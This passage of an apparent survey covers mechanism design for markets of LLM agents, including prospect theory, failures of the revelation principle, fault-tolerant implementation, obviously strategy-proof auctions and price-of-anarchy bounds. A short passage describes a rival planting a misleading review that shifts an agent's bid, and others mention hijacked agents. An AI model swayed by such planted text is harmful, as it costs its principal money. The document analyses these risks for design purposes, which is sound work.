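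The formula does not cover the premiums of about 15% that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had at $10 million, which would need an *r* above 1. The bid already approaches the full value as *r* approaches 1. A model that also counted the principal's existing wealth would give less extreme answers. The calculation also makes the strong assumption that the agents find the equilibrium. Still, it suggests that a designer who worries about stake sensitivity has a reason to prefer the second-price rule when bidders know their values.

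### How prospect theory describes a choice

The bidders in this illustration still maximise expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. People often choose differently, so Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 and revised it as cumulative prospect theory in 1992.

In prospect theory, a person compares each outcome with a reference point, such as what she owns now or the price she expected to pay. If she expected to pay 30 and pays 35, she feels a loss of 5, even if the item is worth 50 to her. A value function *v* turns gains and losses into subjective value. It is steeper for losses, a property called loss aversion. For a typical person, Tversky and Kahneman estimated *v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains and *v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for losses. A gain of 100 has a subjective value of about 58, and a loss of 100 has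 a subjective value of about −129.

A weighting function *w* similarly transforms probabilities. One common form is *w*(*p*) = e^−√(−ln *p*), which the economist Drazen Prelec suggested. It turns a 1% chance into a weight of 12% and a 99% chance into a weight of 90%, so rare events count for more than they should and near-certain ones for less.

When a gamble has several outcomes, the weight of each depends on its rank. For gains, a person starts with the best outcome and works down, and each outcome receives the amount by which its probability raises *w*:

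weight of outcome *j* = *w*(*p*₁ + … + *p*ⱼ) − *w*(*p*₁ + … + *p*ⱼ₋₁)

For losses, she starts from the worst outcome. Suppose a gamble pays 100 with probability 25%, 50 with probability 50%, and nothing otherwise. With Prelec's function, the weights on 100, 50 and 0 are 0.31, 0.28 and 0.42. The middle outcome is the most likely but gets the smallest weight, because the function overweights the best and worst outcomes.

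*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites evidence that language models show both risk aversion and loss aversion, to degrees that vary by model. Prospect theory is therefore a plausible description of some agents. The even-odds gambles in the stakes experiments can't confirm it, because a low certainty equivalent could result from either a curved value function or a low weight on the better outcome.

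### Best against every rival, but not against an unknown one

Someone who is indifferent between two gambles won't mind if a coin decides which one she gets, provided she maximises expected utility, but under prospect theory she may mind. Whether she minds matters more to mechanism design than one might expect.

Phade and Anantharam (2021), in *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents*, give an example with Prelec's weighting function. Gamble *a* gives a value of 4.60 or 0 with equal chances, and gamble *b* gives 3.30 or 1, also with equal chances. Each has an overall value of 2.00. If a fair coin decides between *a* and *b*, the player faces four equally likely outcomes, and her overall value falls to 1.985. She would therefore prefer either gamble to a sure 1.99, but would prefer the sure 1.99 to a coin toss between them.

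Suppose that her honest report brings her gamble *a* if the other player reports "up" and gamble *b* if the other reports "down", while a lie brings her the sure 1.99. Honesty is best against either report, so it is a dominant strategy by the usual definition. But if she thinks the two reports are equally likely, honesty amounts to a coin toss between *a* and *b*, and she does better by lying. Phade and Anantharam call a strategy belief-dominant if it is also best for every belief about what the others will do. The two definitions are equivalent under expected utility but not under prospect theory.

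The second-price auction for an item of known value avoids this problem. Departing from an honest bid can only move probability from better outcomes to worse ones, which is bad under both prospect theory and expected utility theory. The problem arises only when outcomes remain uncertain after all the reports are in, as with a mining licence or a house of unknown condition. Phade and Anantharam cite a 1989 result by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, who showed that the revelation principle holds in general for second-price auctions only if bidders maximise expected utility.

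### How the revelation principle fails

The revelation principle lets a designer consider only mechanisms in which participants report their private information. Phade and Anantharam show that a designer who does this can miss workable rules when participants follow prospect theory. Their main example has two players, three possible types for each player, and five possible outcomes. The table gives the value of each outcome to each type.

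| Type | Chance | I | II | III | IV | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly favourable | 1/2 | 13.616 | 8.616 | 5.816 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Unfavourable | 3/8 | −190 | −100 | −1,000 | −50 | 0 |
| Super favourable | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

The designer can choose among three allocations, each of which always gives both players the same outcome. Allocation *a* gives them I or V with equal probability, *b* gives them II or IV with equal probability, and *c* gives them III for certain.

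The designer wants to choose *c* if either player is super favourable, since that player gains a million. Otherwise the designer wants to toss a fair coin to choose between *a* and *b*, because an unfavourable player prefers this to any other way of mixing the allocations.

Suppose the designer just asks the players for their types and applies this plan. A mildly favourable player who answers honestly faces a 1/8 chance of III, which happens if the other player is super favourable, and a 7/32 chance of each of the other four outcomes. With the example's weighting function, which consists of three straight segments, this lottery is worth 5.699 to her. If she claims to be super favourable, she gets III for certain, which is worth 5.816, so she lies and the plan fails.

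The designer can now adjust only what happens when both players report that they are mildly favourable. Phade and Anantharam check every possible mix of allocations for that case and find that honest reporting yields at most 5.799, which is still less than 5.816. Therefore, no mechanism in which players report only their types can carry out the plan.

A slightly odder mechanism can implement the plan. The designer replaces the message "mildly favourable" with two messages, "mildly favourable, *a*" and "mildly favourable, *b*". Each mildly favourable player privately tosses a coin to decide which to send. If nobody is super favourable, the designer follows the letter sent. If two mildly favourable players send different letters, or both players are unfavourable, the designer tosses a coin instead. Seen from outside, *a* and *b* are still equally likely, as the plan requires.

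The difference is that the player now knows how her coin landed when she sends her message. If it came up *a*, she faces a 3/8 chance each of I and V, a 1/16 chance each of II and IV, and a 1/8 chance of III. This gamble and the corresponding one after *b* are each worth 5.824 to her. That is more than 5.816, so she no longer wants to pose as super favourable. The other two types have no reason to lie either.

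### A mediator with private messages

The player was willing to reveal her type if she knew something about the allocation that the other player did not. The designer can give her this knowledge directly. Phade and Anantharam call this a mediated mechanism, in which the operator follows three steps.

1. It draws a random message for each player from a distribution that it has announced, and sends each message privately.
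2. Each player reads her message and reports her type.
3. The operator chooses the allocation, using both the messages and the reports.

In the example, the operator tosses one coin per player and tells each player only her own result. The players then report their types honestly, and the operator adds the letters *a* and *b* itself.

Phade and Anantharam prove that if any mechanism achieves a plan in equilibrium, a mediated mechanism with honest reports achieves it too. Their construction moves all the randomness from the players to the operator. For each type a player might have, the operator draws in advance the message that type would have sent in the original mechanism, then shows the player the whole list. When she reports her type, the operator looks up the corresponding message.

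The messages usually have to be private. If they are public, the principle again fails for ordinary equilibria, though it holds for dominant strategies. It is still not known whether the principle holds for dominant strategies when messages are private.

The example proves that the revelation principle can fail, but it gives little indication of how often it fails or how much is lost when it does. Phade and Anantharam chose the numbers to make the point, and a player gains only about 2% by lying. The repair also requires the designer to know the possible value and weighting functions and how common they are. The operator could offer each player a menu of gambles instead of asking for her type, but the menu may need one gamble for every possible type, and Phade and Anantharam concede that finding out people's weighting functions may be impossible in practice. LLM agents also pose a problem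 for the proof, which assumes that the mediator's message changes only what the player knows. The message becomes part of an LLM agent's prompt, so if the agent is sensitive to wording, the message might also change what it prefers.

### Choices without a ranking

Prospect theory still gives each participant a stable way of ranking gambles. *Behavioral Implementation* (de Clippel, 2012), a working paper that appeared in the *American Economic Review* two years later, assumes no such ranking. It describes a participant by a choice function, which lists what she would pick from every possible menu. These choices need not be consistent with one another. A hiring committee member might pick candidate *b* from *a*, *b* and *c*, but pick *a* once a weaker candidate who resembles *a* joins the list. Psychologists call this the attraction effect.

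If participants have no ranking of outcomes, "best response" needs a new definition. Given the others' messages, the outcomes a participant can reach by varying her own message form her menu. In de Clippel's version of a Nash equilibrium, the messages together produce an outcome that every participant would pick from her own menu.

This small change affects the revelation principle again. In the standard theory, a designer can delete messages that nobody sends. Here an unused message still adds an option to the menu, and that option may change what the participant picks. De Clippel proves a weaker principle for dominant strategies, under which the designer can still rely on honest reports of types but may have to keep some unused messages as decoys so that participants choose to report honestly.

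His most useful example for designers concerns temptation. Someone chooses salad over pizza when those are the only options, but orders the pizza when a burger is also on the menu. In the model, a person with willpower *k* picks the healthiest dish among those with at most *k* more tempting alternatives. With a willpower of 1, she can choose the salad when only the pizza tempts her more. If the burger also tempts her more than the salad, she can no longer choose the salad, so she picks the pizza as the healthier of the other two.

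Now suppose three such people have to choose one dish for the group. The designer puts each person in charge of one dish. Each may propose her own dish with a number that shows how strongly she insists, and the highest number wins. Whatever the others do, she faces at most two options, her own dish and the one that would win without her. She can always pick the healthier dish from a menu of two, so the group ends up with the salad in every equilibrium. In general, this works if the participants' willpower adds up to at least the number of dishes.

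The same idea might help with agents whose choices depend on which other options they see. Claude Opus 5, for instance, switched at a noticeably different amount when it saw all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time. Even if the designer can't correct how an agent chooses, they can keep the menu small and constant.

The approach has strict limits, though. Suppose the designer can't rule out that participants rank any three outcomes in any order. De Clippel shows that any efficient rule that picks a single outcome, and can pick at least three different ones, makes one participant something close to a dictator. If she has a favourite that she would choose from every menu, the rule must select it. Similar results hold for fully rational participants, so allowing for irrationality only partly avoids the problem. To do better, as in the case of temptation, the designer has to know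 what kind of irrationality the participants have. The basic model also assumes that participants know one another's choice functions, which is hard to imagine when agents in a market come from different companies and change with every update.

### Wrong guesses about the others

A participant may know her own preferences perfectly and still misjudge how others will play. In equilibrium, each participant predicts this correctly, which is a lot to expect of someone new to the rules. Level-*k* models replace these correct predictions with guesses that vary in sophistication. A level-0 participant follows a simple habit, such as naming a random price. A level-1 participant best responds to level 0, a level-2 participant to level 1, and so on.

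In Erika and Peter's piano sale, suppose level-0 traders name random prices between 0 and 1, the range of the two values. If Peter is at level 1 and values the piano at *v*, his best offer is 2*v*/3. If Erika is at level 1 and values it at *c*, her best asking price is 2*c*/3 + 1/3. They trade only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 0.5, so they capture half of the possible gains, compared with about 84% in the best equilibrium.

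At level 2, each expects the other to behave like a level-1 trader. Peter then offers 2*v*/3 + 1/9 and Erika asks 2*c*/3 + 2/9, at least when they see any chance of a deal. They capture more than 90% of the gains, because each makes a concession in the mistaken belief that the other will be stubborn. The rules and the values are the same in all these cases, so the whole difference comes from the depth of reasoning, and deeper reasoning does not bring the traders steadily closer to equilibrium.

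Vincent Crawford found that in this kind of trade, a designer who can predict the traders' mistaken beliefs can sometimes use them to secure more trade than is possible in equilibrium. Relying on such predictions is risky in a market of LLM agents, since a new model version might reason one step further than the old one.

Geoffroy de Clippel, Rene Saran and Roberto Serrano asked in 2019 what a designer can achieve without assuming that participants reason at a particular level. They required full implementation, in which every solution of the game must give the intended outcome. Novikov notes that designers looking for the best mechanism usually settle for partial implementation, in which one good solution is enough. If the designer intends a single outcome for each combination of types, the plan must still be incentive compatible in the usual sense, even when participants use level-*k* reasoning.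 That is, honesty must be best on average for someone who expects the others to be honest. This requirement no longer applies if the designer accepts any of several outcomes.

Rubbini (2023) makes the reason clearer in a more general treatment, *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations*. He assumes only that for each type of each participant, the game has some solution in which that type would not gain by imitating another. Different types may have different solutions in mind. If all solutions lead to the same plan, that plan must meet every type's condition, which amounts to ordinary incentive compatibility. If solutions may lead to different acceptable plans, different plans can meet different types' conditions, and no single plan has to meet them all.

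Rubbini concludes that some classic results hold for many kinds of imperfect reasoners. For example, no rule can guarantee every worthwhile sale of the piano without a subsidy, even if the traders misjudge each other. His condition fails for some models, including cursed equilibrium, in which people underestimate how much others' actions depend on what those others know. Such participants may overlook a profitable lie, so a designer could carry out plans that would tempt a sharper participant to cheat. LLM agents might overlook such lies too, but a plan that depends on this would stop working once someone deployed a better model.

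Level-*k* theory also keeps the standard assumptions about preferences. The participants in Rubbini's model have false expectations, but they maximise expected utility given those expectations. The theory therefore applies to agents that misjudge their rivals, but not to agents whose valuation of an item changes from one prompt to the next.

### Participants who may do anything

*Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) assumes that up to *k* of the *n* participants may be faulty and may act in any way, and it does not try to describe their mistakes. The idea comes from computer science, where engineers build networks that keep working when some processors send false information. Nobody knows which participants are faulty, and the others know only the limit *k*. A faulty participant could be confused or malicious, or could care about something the designer has not considered, so the description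 would fit both hijacked and careless LLM agents.

Eliaz requires that every non-faulty participant find the intended action best, whichever *k* or fewer of the others are faulty and whatever the faulty ones do. With *k* = 0 this condition defines a Nash equilibrium, and with *k* = *n* − 1 it defines an equilibrium in dominant strategies. The outcome must also remain acceptable when up to *k* participants depart from their intended actions.

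The second-price auction meets the first requirement but fails the second. Suppose three bidders value an item at 30, 28 and 10, and the third bidder's agent mistakenly bids 40. Because the auction is strategy-proof, the other two still can't do better than bid their true values. But the mistake gives the item to the bidder who values it least, so welfare is 10 instead of 30, and the third principal pays 30 for something worth 10.

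Eliaz proves that a designer can satisfy both requirements if *k* is less than *n*/2 − 1 and the plan has two properties. First, the plan must accept any outcome that all participants but one consider the best. Second, it must satisfy *k*-monotonicity, which applies whenever an outcome is acceptable under one set of preferences but not under another. There must then be some alternative that at least *k* + 1 participants consider no better than the outcome under the first set, and that at least one of these participants prefers to the outcome under the second. Because of the limit on *k*, the result covers one faulty participant only if there are at least five participants in total, and ten only if there are at least 23.

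His proof uses a mechanism in which each participant announces everyone's preferences, an outcome and a whole number. With five participants and at most one fault, it works as follows.

- If at least four announce the same preferences and the same acceptable outcome, that outcome stands.
- If exactly three agree, their outcome stands unless the other two both name the same alternative, and this alternative would be no improvement for either of them according to the preferences that the three have announced. In that case the alternative replaces it.
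- In all other cases, whoever has announced the highest number chooses the outcome.

The second rule matters most. At least one of the two dissenters is not faulty, so a single faulty participant can't overturn a correct decision. If the majority has told the truth, a dissenter gains nothing from the switch, so a careful participant will support a challenge only if the majority has misreported the preferences.

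This mechanism is hardly usable as a model of a real market. Participants have to know one another's preferences, and no trading platform would adopt the contest over the highest number, which is a device for proofs. The mechanism can also have other, undesirable Nash equilibria, which Eliaz argues are unstable because they require participants to guess exactly what others believe about the faults. Later work removes some of these obstacles. Doghmi and Ziad extend the approach to participants with incomplete information about each other. *Direct Implementation* describes a much simpler mechanism in which participants announce what they know, and fault tolerance predicts that they will do so honestly if there are at least five of them and all are slightly averse to lying.

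The limit on *k* is harder to accept. It requires the faulty participants to be a minority, which is reasonable when people make unrelated mistakes. But if most of the agents in a market run on the same model, one misleading phrase could make all those agents faulty at once.

### When somebody else writes the prompt

These theories allow for non-standard preferences, but they assume that the preferences are the participant's own. Players in Phade and Anantharam's model have fixed value and weighting functions, de Clippel's participants have fixed choice functions, and level-*k* players know what they want. Reusens and colleagues point out that an LLM agent has to infer what its principal wants from the prompt, the conversation so far, past purchases and other context. They also cite findings that language models are more susceptible to nudges than people are, and that updating a model can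 shift market shares substantially.

The closest theory is a short discussion at the end of de Clippel's paper. He adds a set of frames, such as the order of a list or a default option, and lets each participant's choice function depend on the frame. The designer picks one frame before the game starts, and the earlier results then apply. A marketplace that writes every listing in a standard format plays roughly the same role as this designer, provided that it aims to serve buyers. A platform that earns a commission on each sale may prefer a frame that makes agents bid more.

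This model does not cover a frame that a rival chooses. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, whose bid in a second-price auction falls from 30 to 24 when the wording changes, gets the new wording from a review posted by a rival who values the item at 26. The rival bids her true value, wins and pays 24, so she gains 2 at the principal's expense.

The rival profited from a misleading review, which the designer did not count as a message. If such reviews count as messages, the second-price auction is no longer strategy-proof, because the rival does better with a misleading review than with an honest one. To restore strategy-proofness, the designer has to keep such texts away from the agent or commit the agent to a valuation before it reads them.

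## Theory: rules that demand little reasoning from participants

Behavioural mechanism design usually requires the designer to know what mistakes participants make, and she will rarely know this in a market of frequently updated agents from many companies. She can instead look for rules that depend less on how participants think. Economists first looked for rules that don't require participants to have correct beliefs about others, and only later for rules that require less reasoning.

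### Robustness to beliefs

The economist Robert Wilson argued in 1987 that game theory is good at analysing trading rules that everybody really does know, but is weakened by assuming that everybody also knows what one bidder thinks about another's preferences. He expected progress to come from "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge". In *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2012) describe how they formalised this idea.

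In the standard model, a participant's type usually determines both her preferences and her beliefs about the others. Bergemann and Morris split the type into a payoff part, θᵢ, and a belief part, which covers what she thinks about the others' information, what she thinks they think about hers, and so on. The designer looks for rules that work whatever the participants believe.

Their 2005 article *Robust Mechanism Design* shows that this amounts to a much simpler condition when the designer wants a single outcome for each combination of payoff types, or can set payments freely. The condition is that no participant who later learned everyone's information would regret an honest report, provided that the others were honest too. With private values, this is the same as strategy-proofness.

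The proviso about the others matters when values are not purely private. Suppose two bidders each estimate the value of a house, and the house is worth to each bidder her own estimate plus half of the other's. If their estimates are 20 and 12, the house is worth 20 + 6 = 26 to the first bidder and 12 + 10 = 22 to the second. The auction sells it to the bidder with the higher estimate, and she pays what the house would be worth to her if her estimate equalled her rival's, which is 12 + 6 = 18. The first bidder gains 26 − 18 = 8, and no other report would have gained her more.

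Suppose the second bidder's agent misreads a survey and reports 18 instead of 12. The first bidder still wins, but she pays 18 + 9 = 27 for a house worth 26 to her, so she loses 1 by reporting honestly. Robustness to beliefs protects a participant who is badly wrong about how rich or keen her rivals are, but it does not protect her from rivals who misreport. With private values, rivals' errors can't make honesty unwise, but a participant still has to recognise that honesty is best, and the theory assumes that she does.

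Bidders' beliefs about their rivals matter more in a first-price auction than in a second-price auction. Bergemann and Morris cite work by Hanming Fang and Stephen Morris in which each bidder knows her own value and also has a noisy signal of her rival's. The two formats then no longer raise the same revenue on average, and neither always raises more. Agents that look up their competitors before bidding would routinely create this situation.

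Other economists guard against the worst case by choosing the mechanism whose lowest payoff, over all the preferences participants might have, is as high as possible. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, points out that many mechanisms can tie on this criterion, including some that are never better than a rival mechanism and sometimes worse. The strictest tie-break in the paper essentially compares the second-worst case, then the third-worst, and so on. In an auction model, it selects rules that give the item to the bidder who values it most, but in a model of a public good with many users, it selects a rule that rarely provides the good unless nearly everybody values it highly. This approach accounts for the different preferences participants might have, but not for the mistakes they might make.

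### When honesty is obvious

In an ascending clock auction, the price rises in steps and each bidder decides only whether to stay or leave. In theory, the price at which she plans to leave works like a sealed bid under the second-price rule, but people bid differently in the two formats. In *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, Li (2024) describes a 1987 experiment in which John Kagel and his co-authors told subjects what a prize was worth to them and had them bid 30 times. The price settled at the second-highest value, as theory predicts, in 76% of the ascending auctions but in at most 20% of the sealed ones.

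Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, explains the gap with a stricter definition of dominance. Take a strategy *S*, any other strategy *S*′, and any decision point *I* at which the two first call for different actions. *S* is obviously dominant if, in every such comparison,

best payoff from *S*′ after *I* ≤ worst payoff from *S* after *I*

where "best" and "worst" range over everything that the other participants and chance might do once play has reached *I*. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has such a strategy, whatever her preferences. Ordinary dominance compares the two strategies against the same behaviour by the others. Obvious dominance compares the luckiest deviation with the unluckiest honest play, even if they would require the rivals to behave differently.

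The clock auction passes this test. Suppose a bidder values the item at 30 and plans to stay while the price is below 30 and leave when it reaches 30.

- If the price is below 30, the only way to depart from the plan is to leave, which pays 0. Following the plan means either winning for less than 30 or leaving at 30, so it pays at least 0.
- If the price has reached 30, following the plan pays 0. Staying can only win the item for 30 or more, so it pays at most 0.

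Every deviation must begin in one of these two ways, which completes the proof. The sealed second-price auction fails, as one comparison shows. A bid of 31 might win at a price of 5 and gain 25, while an honest bid of 30 might lose and gain 0. To see that 30 is still the better bid, the bidder has to notice that it would also have won at a price of 5.

Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a certain kind of limited reasoner can recognize it as dominant. This reasoner knows which outcomes could follow each of her moves, but not how they depend on what the other participants do. To her, a second-price auction looks the same as a third-price auction, in which the highest bidder pays the third-highest bid. In both, she either wins and pays no more than her bid or loses and pays nothing. But in a third-price auction a bidder can profit by bidding above her value, so one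 who confuses the two may overbid in a second-price auction. A language model trained on text about many auction formats could plausibly make this mistake.

A second theorem concerns trust in the organiser. A choice rule has an obviously strategy-proof version if and only if the organiser can carry it out by promising each participant only what she can check for herself. In a sealed auction, the winner can't detect a fake bid just below her own. In a clock auction, a seller who invents a rival doesn't know when the real bidder will leave, and so risks losing the sale. The bidder may still pay more than she should, but staying until the price reaches 30 remains her best strategy.

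If a single item must go to the bidder who values it most and only the winner pays, every obviously strategy-proof auction is an ascending auction. The US Federal Communications Commission used the reverse format in an auction that ended in 2017, offering television stations falling prices to give up their frequencies. Each station only had to stay in until the price fell below the value it placed on its licence, although the software behind the offers was far too complicated for most stations to check. Auctions of several items are harder, and *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023) studies how much welfare obviously strategy-proof rules can secure when bidders want combinations.

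Obvious strategy-proofness also rules out any group deviation that makes every member strictly better off. But this guarantee does not cover side payments, so it does not stop a bidder ring that pays its members to stay out.

The definition also doesn't account for slips. If a clock rises from 0 in steps of 1, our bidder has to make about 30 decisions instead of the single one in a sealed auction, and she can't return after leaving. If she has a 1% chance of leaving by accident at each step, she has only a 74% chance of reaching 30. Leaving at a price of 3 has the same effect as a sealed bid of 3. The clock is therefore safer only if it makes each decision much more reliable. The evidence so far favours the clock, since Zhu and colleagues found smaller errors under it with all four of the older models they tested. A platform could also ask an agent to confirm before it leaves.

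### Deferred acceptance

No similar redesign is generally available for school matching. *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof* (Ashlagi and Gonczarowski, 2015) proves this with three students, A, B and C, and three schools with one place each. School X gives priority to A, then B, then C. School Y ranks them B, C, A, and school Z ranks them C, A, B.

Suppose the clearing house asks questions one at a time, and A is the first to get one that matters. Her true order is Y, X, Z, but she could answer as though it were Z, Y, X.

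| A's answers | B's order | C's order | A's school |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest: Y, X, Z | Z, Y, X | Y, X, Z | X |
| false: Z, Y, X | X, Z, Y | X, Z, Y | Y |

She can get X by being honest and Y, which she prefers, by lying. The two results require different preferences from B and C, so lying would not help her in any actual case. But she has to work that out case by case, and obvious strategy-proofness is meant to spare her that reasoning. The example is symmetric, so the same problem arises if B or C comes first. No other stable mechanism does better, because deferred acceptance is the only one that is strategy-proof for students. In large markets with random priorities, some three schools and three students will almost certainly have the pattern in this example.

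An obviously strategy-proof version does exist when priorities are acyclic. Priorities contain a cycle if one school ranks three students in the order *a*, *b*, *c* and another ranks *c* above *a*. Without cycles, the remaining schools always have at most two top-priority students between them. If there is only one, she takes her favourite remaining school. If there are two, the clearing house asks each of them, for every school where she comes first, whether it is her favourite of those left. If she says yes, she gets it immediately. If she says no, she keeps her claim to it while she tries for something better. If neither student's favourite is a school where she comes first, both get their favourites. In every case, a student can safely answer honestly without thinking about the other student.

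Acyclic priorities are sufficient but not necessary for deferred acceptance to be obviously strategyproof. *Classification of Priorities Such That Deferred Acceptance is Obviously Strategyproof* (Thomas, 2020) identifies exactly which priorities qualify. The only others that do follow a very limited pattern in which all but two of the priority lists are identical. If a city gives priority for distance at one school and for siblings at another, its priorities will usually not qualify.

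A designer who is willing to give up stability can use an easier rule that draws the participants in random order and lets each pick from what is left. Pycia and Troyan (2016) show in *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority* that when no money changes hands, this is the only symmetric and efficient rule that is also obviously strategy-proof. In Li's experiment with four people and four prizes, 93% of games ended as theory predicts when people picked in turn, compared with 64% when they submitted rankings in advance.

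### Shorter plans and simpler beliefs

Obvious strategy-proofness still permits some very demanding games. If White can force a win from some position in chess, the winning strategy is obviously dominant, since its worst result is a win and no deviation can do better. Grandmasters often miss such wins because finding them requires planning many moves ahead.

Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan limit how far ahead a participant can see. At each decision, she plans only for the moments she can foresee. The plan's worst possible outcome must be at least as good as the best possible outcome of any alternative, whatever she does at the moments she can't foresee. If she foresees all her later decisions, this standard is the same as obvious dominance. If she foresees only her present decision, the standard is much stricter, but a take-it-or-leave-it price still meets it.

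In a clock auction, a bidder needs to think only one step ahead. At a price of 1, our bidder can reason that leaving earns her 0, while staying now and leaving at 2 earns at least 0 and perhaps 29. At 2, she drops the plan to leave and reasons the same way about 3. Software that handles each price in a separate call, with no memory of the last one, could therefore play perfectly without an overall strategy, as long as each prompt repeats how much the item is worth to the agent.

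Other rules lack a dominant strategy but still reduce how much participants must guess about each other. If Erika and Peter each name a price for her piano and trade at the midpoint, Erika's best price depends on what Peter will offer, which depends on what he thinks she will ask, and so on. If Erika instead names a price that Peter can take or leave, he should accept whenever the piano is worth more to him than that price, so she only needs to estimate how much it might be worth to him.

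Tilman Börgers and Jiangtao Li call a mechanism strategically simple if each participant, whatever they believe about the others' preferences, can use that belief alone to find a strategy that is best against every sensible strategy the others might use. A strategy is sensible if no alternative does at least as well in every case. They prove that in every strategically simple mechanism for a sale between two people, one side chooses a price from a permitted list or declines to trade, and the other side says yes or no.

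This simplicity reduces trade somewhat. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the piano is worth *c* to Erika, her best price is (1 + *c*)/2. The two then capture 75% of the possible gains, compared with about 84% in the best equilibrium under the midpoint rule. But that equilibrium requires each to predict the other correctly, and the level-1 traders captured only 50%. Erika's agent can still misprice the piano if it is wrong about what buyers will pay, so the simple rule protects the buyer's side much better than the seller's.

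A designer may not want simple rules. In *Are simple mechanisms optimal when agents are unsophisticated?*, Jiangtao Li and Piotr Dworczak ask whether a designer should offer unsophisticated participants a simple mechanism. She can't predict how they will play a more complex one, but she might still benefit from confusing them. A marketplace that profits from its users' mistakes therefore has little reason to choose the rules described here.

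### How much welfare strategic bidding can destroy

First-price auctions offer no dominant strategy, but they are easy to run, and the winner can check the price. To judge whether that is a good bargain, computer scientists calculate the price of anarchy, which is the lowest possible value of

expected welfare in equilibrium / expected welfare if the item always went to the bidder who values it most

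over all equilibria and all distributions of values. Despite the name, a high number is good, and 1 means that nothing is lost.

In equilibrium, a first-price auction achieves at least half of the maximum welfare on average. A bidder with value *v* can always bid *v*/2. If the winning bid *p* would otherwise be below *v*/2, she wins and gains *v*/2. If *p* is higher, she may gain nothing, but she never loses money. Her gain is therefore always at least *v*/2 − *p*, and in equilibrium she must do at least this well on average. For the bidder who values the item most, *v* is the maximum welfare. Her gain plus the seller's revenue, *p*, is therefore at least half of that maximum on average.

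The bound improves if her fallback is to draw her bid *b* at random between 0 and (1 − 1/e)*v*, with density 1/(*v* − *b*). Her expected gain is then at least (1 − 1/e)*v* − *p*, so equilibrium welfare is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum. Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos published this bound in 2013, and it holds even when the bidders' values are correlated. Yaonan Jin and Pinyan Lu have shown that the figure rises to 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%, when values are independent, and that no higher guarantee is possible in that case.

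*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, October 2026) examines what these bounds imply for a market in which AI models bid to answer users' prompts. A model's value for a prompt is its expected reward for answering minus the cost of producing the answer. The guarantee improves under several conditions that such markets might meet.

Competition between bidders of similar strength matters most. If at least two bidders always value the prompt at no less than a fraction α of the expected best value, welfare is at least (1 − 1/e) + α/e of the maximum, or about 82% when α is one half. If bidders do not always reach that level, more of them are needed to raise the guarantee. With two bidders that reach 90% of the expected best value at least 90% of the time, the guarantee stays at about 63%, but it rises to 74% with four such bidders and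 to 84% with 16.

Trivedi and colleagues also prove that the 86.5% bound holds approximately when models' values are nearly independent given the prompt. This condition may be realistic, since models' values are correlated partly because some prompts are hard for all of them. The theorem shows that the loss in the bound shrinks to zero as the remaining dependence does, but it doesn't give a usable figure for that loss.

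A platform can create some of these conditions itself. Its routing rule can exclude weak models before the bidding, although it may exclude the best model by mistake. The platform can also enter its own model, which publicly bids its full value and so acts as a reserve price. If this model's value averages half of the expected best value, the guarantee is again about 82%.

Trivedi's team tested the theory by simulating auctions among 110 models, and among smaller groups of four, on more than 30,000 prompts with known scores. With all the models bidding, the auction achieved 99.2% of the maximum welfare, compared with 89.4% for sending each type of prompt to the model with the best average score on that type.

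| Group | Largest loss the bound allows | Simulated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Four similar general models | 24.2% | 0.4% |
| Four general models with different strengths | 27.4% | 1.2% |
| Two strong models and two weak ones | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| One strong model and three weak ones | 29.9% | 5.1% |

The simulated losses come from the equilibria with the lowest welfare. A strong model without a serious rival bids well below its value and sometimes loses to a weaker model. Adding a second strong model almost eliminates this problem.

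A solver, not a language model, computed the bids in these simulations, and the theorems assume that every bidder is in equilibrium, knows its own value and never bids above it. Real agents will not meet these assumptions exactly, but the 63% bound is fairly robust because its proof only requires each bidder to do as well as one particular fallback. If each agent falls short of that by a small amount on average, guaranteed welfare falls by no more than the sum of these amounts. Consistent with this, the full market still reached 98.8% in the solver's worst-case runs, which let bidders give up as much as 5% of their best attainable profit. The sharper bounds depend on more properties of the equilibrium, so they may be less robust.

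Errors about an agent's own ability are more dangerous. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 and answering costs nothing. One model solves the prompt 80% of the time and estimates its success rate correctly. Another solves it 50% of the time but estimates 90%, so it may well outbid the better model. If it wins, welfare falls from 8 to 5, and a model with an even larger error could bring welfare close to zero. None of the bounds covers this case or how welfare is divided between the principals and the seller.

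### Selling to a predictable buyer

Bidders who learn by trial and error don't need to understand the auction, but a seller who knows how they learn can exploit them. Mark Braverman and three co-authors proved this in 2018 for buyers who mostly choose whatever has paid best so far. Many standard learning algorithms work this way and guarantee "no regret", meaning that over many rounds the buyer does about as well as if she had stuck to the best single option.

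In a simplified example of the trick, a buyer values an item at 10 in half of the rounds and at 30 in the other half. She keeps a separate tally for each value and keeps buying as long as her past purchases at that value have paid off overall. The best fixed price is 30, which earns the seller 15 per round on average. The seller instead changes the price twice in 100 rounds.

| Rounds | Price | When her value is 10 | When her value is 30 |
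|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 0 | buys, gains 10 | buys, gains 30 |
| 31–60 | 20 | buys, loses 10 | buys, gains 10 |
| 61–100 | 60 | stays out | buys, loses 30 |

The early bargains make the buyer willing to keep buying at the later prices, which wipe out her early gains. The seller earns 18 per round, and the buyer ends with nothing. She has no regret in the technical sense, because never buying would also have left her with nothing. Braverman and his co-authors show that with a more elaborate design, a seller who knows only how often each value occurs can take almost all of the buyer's value, which here would be 20 per round. They also found a learning algorithm that limits the seller to roughly what the best fixed price would earn.

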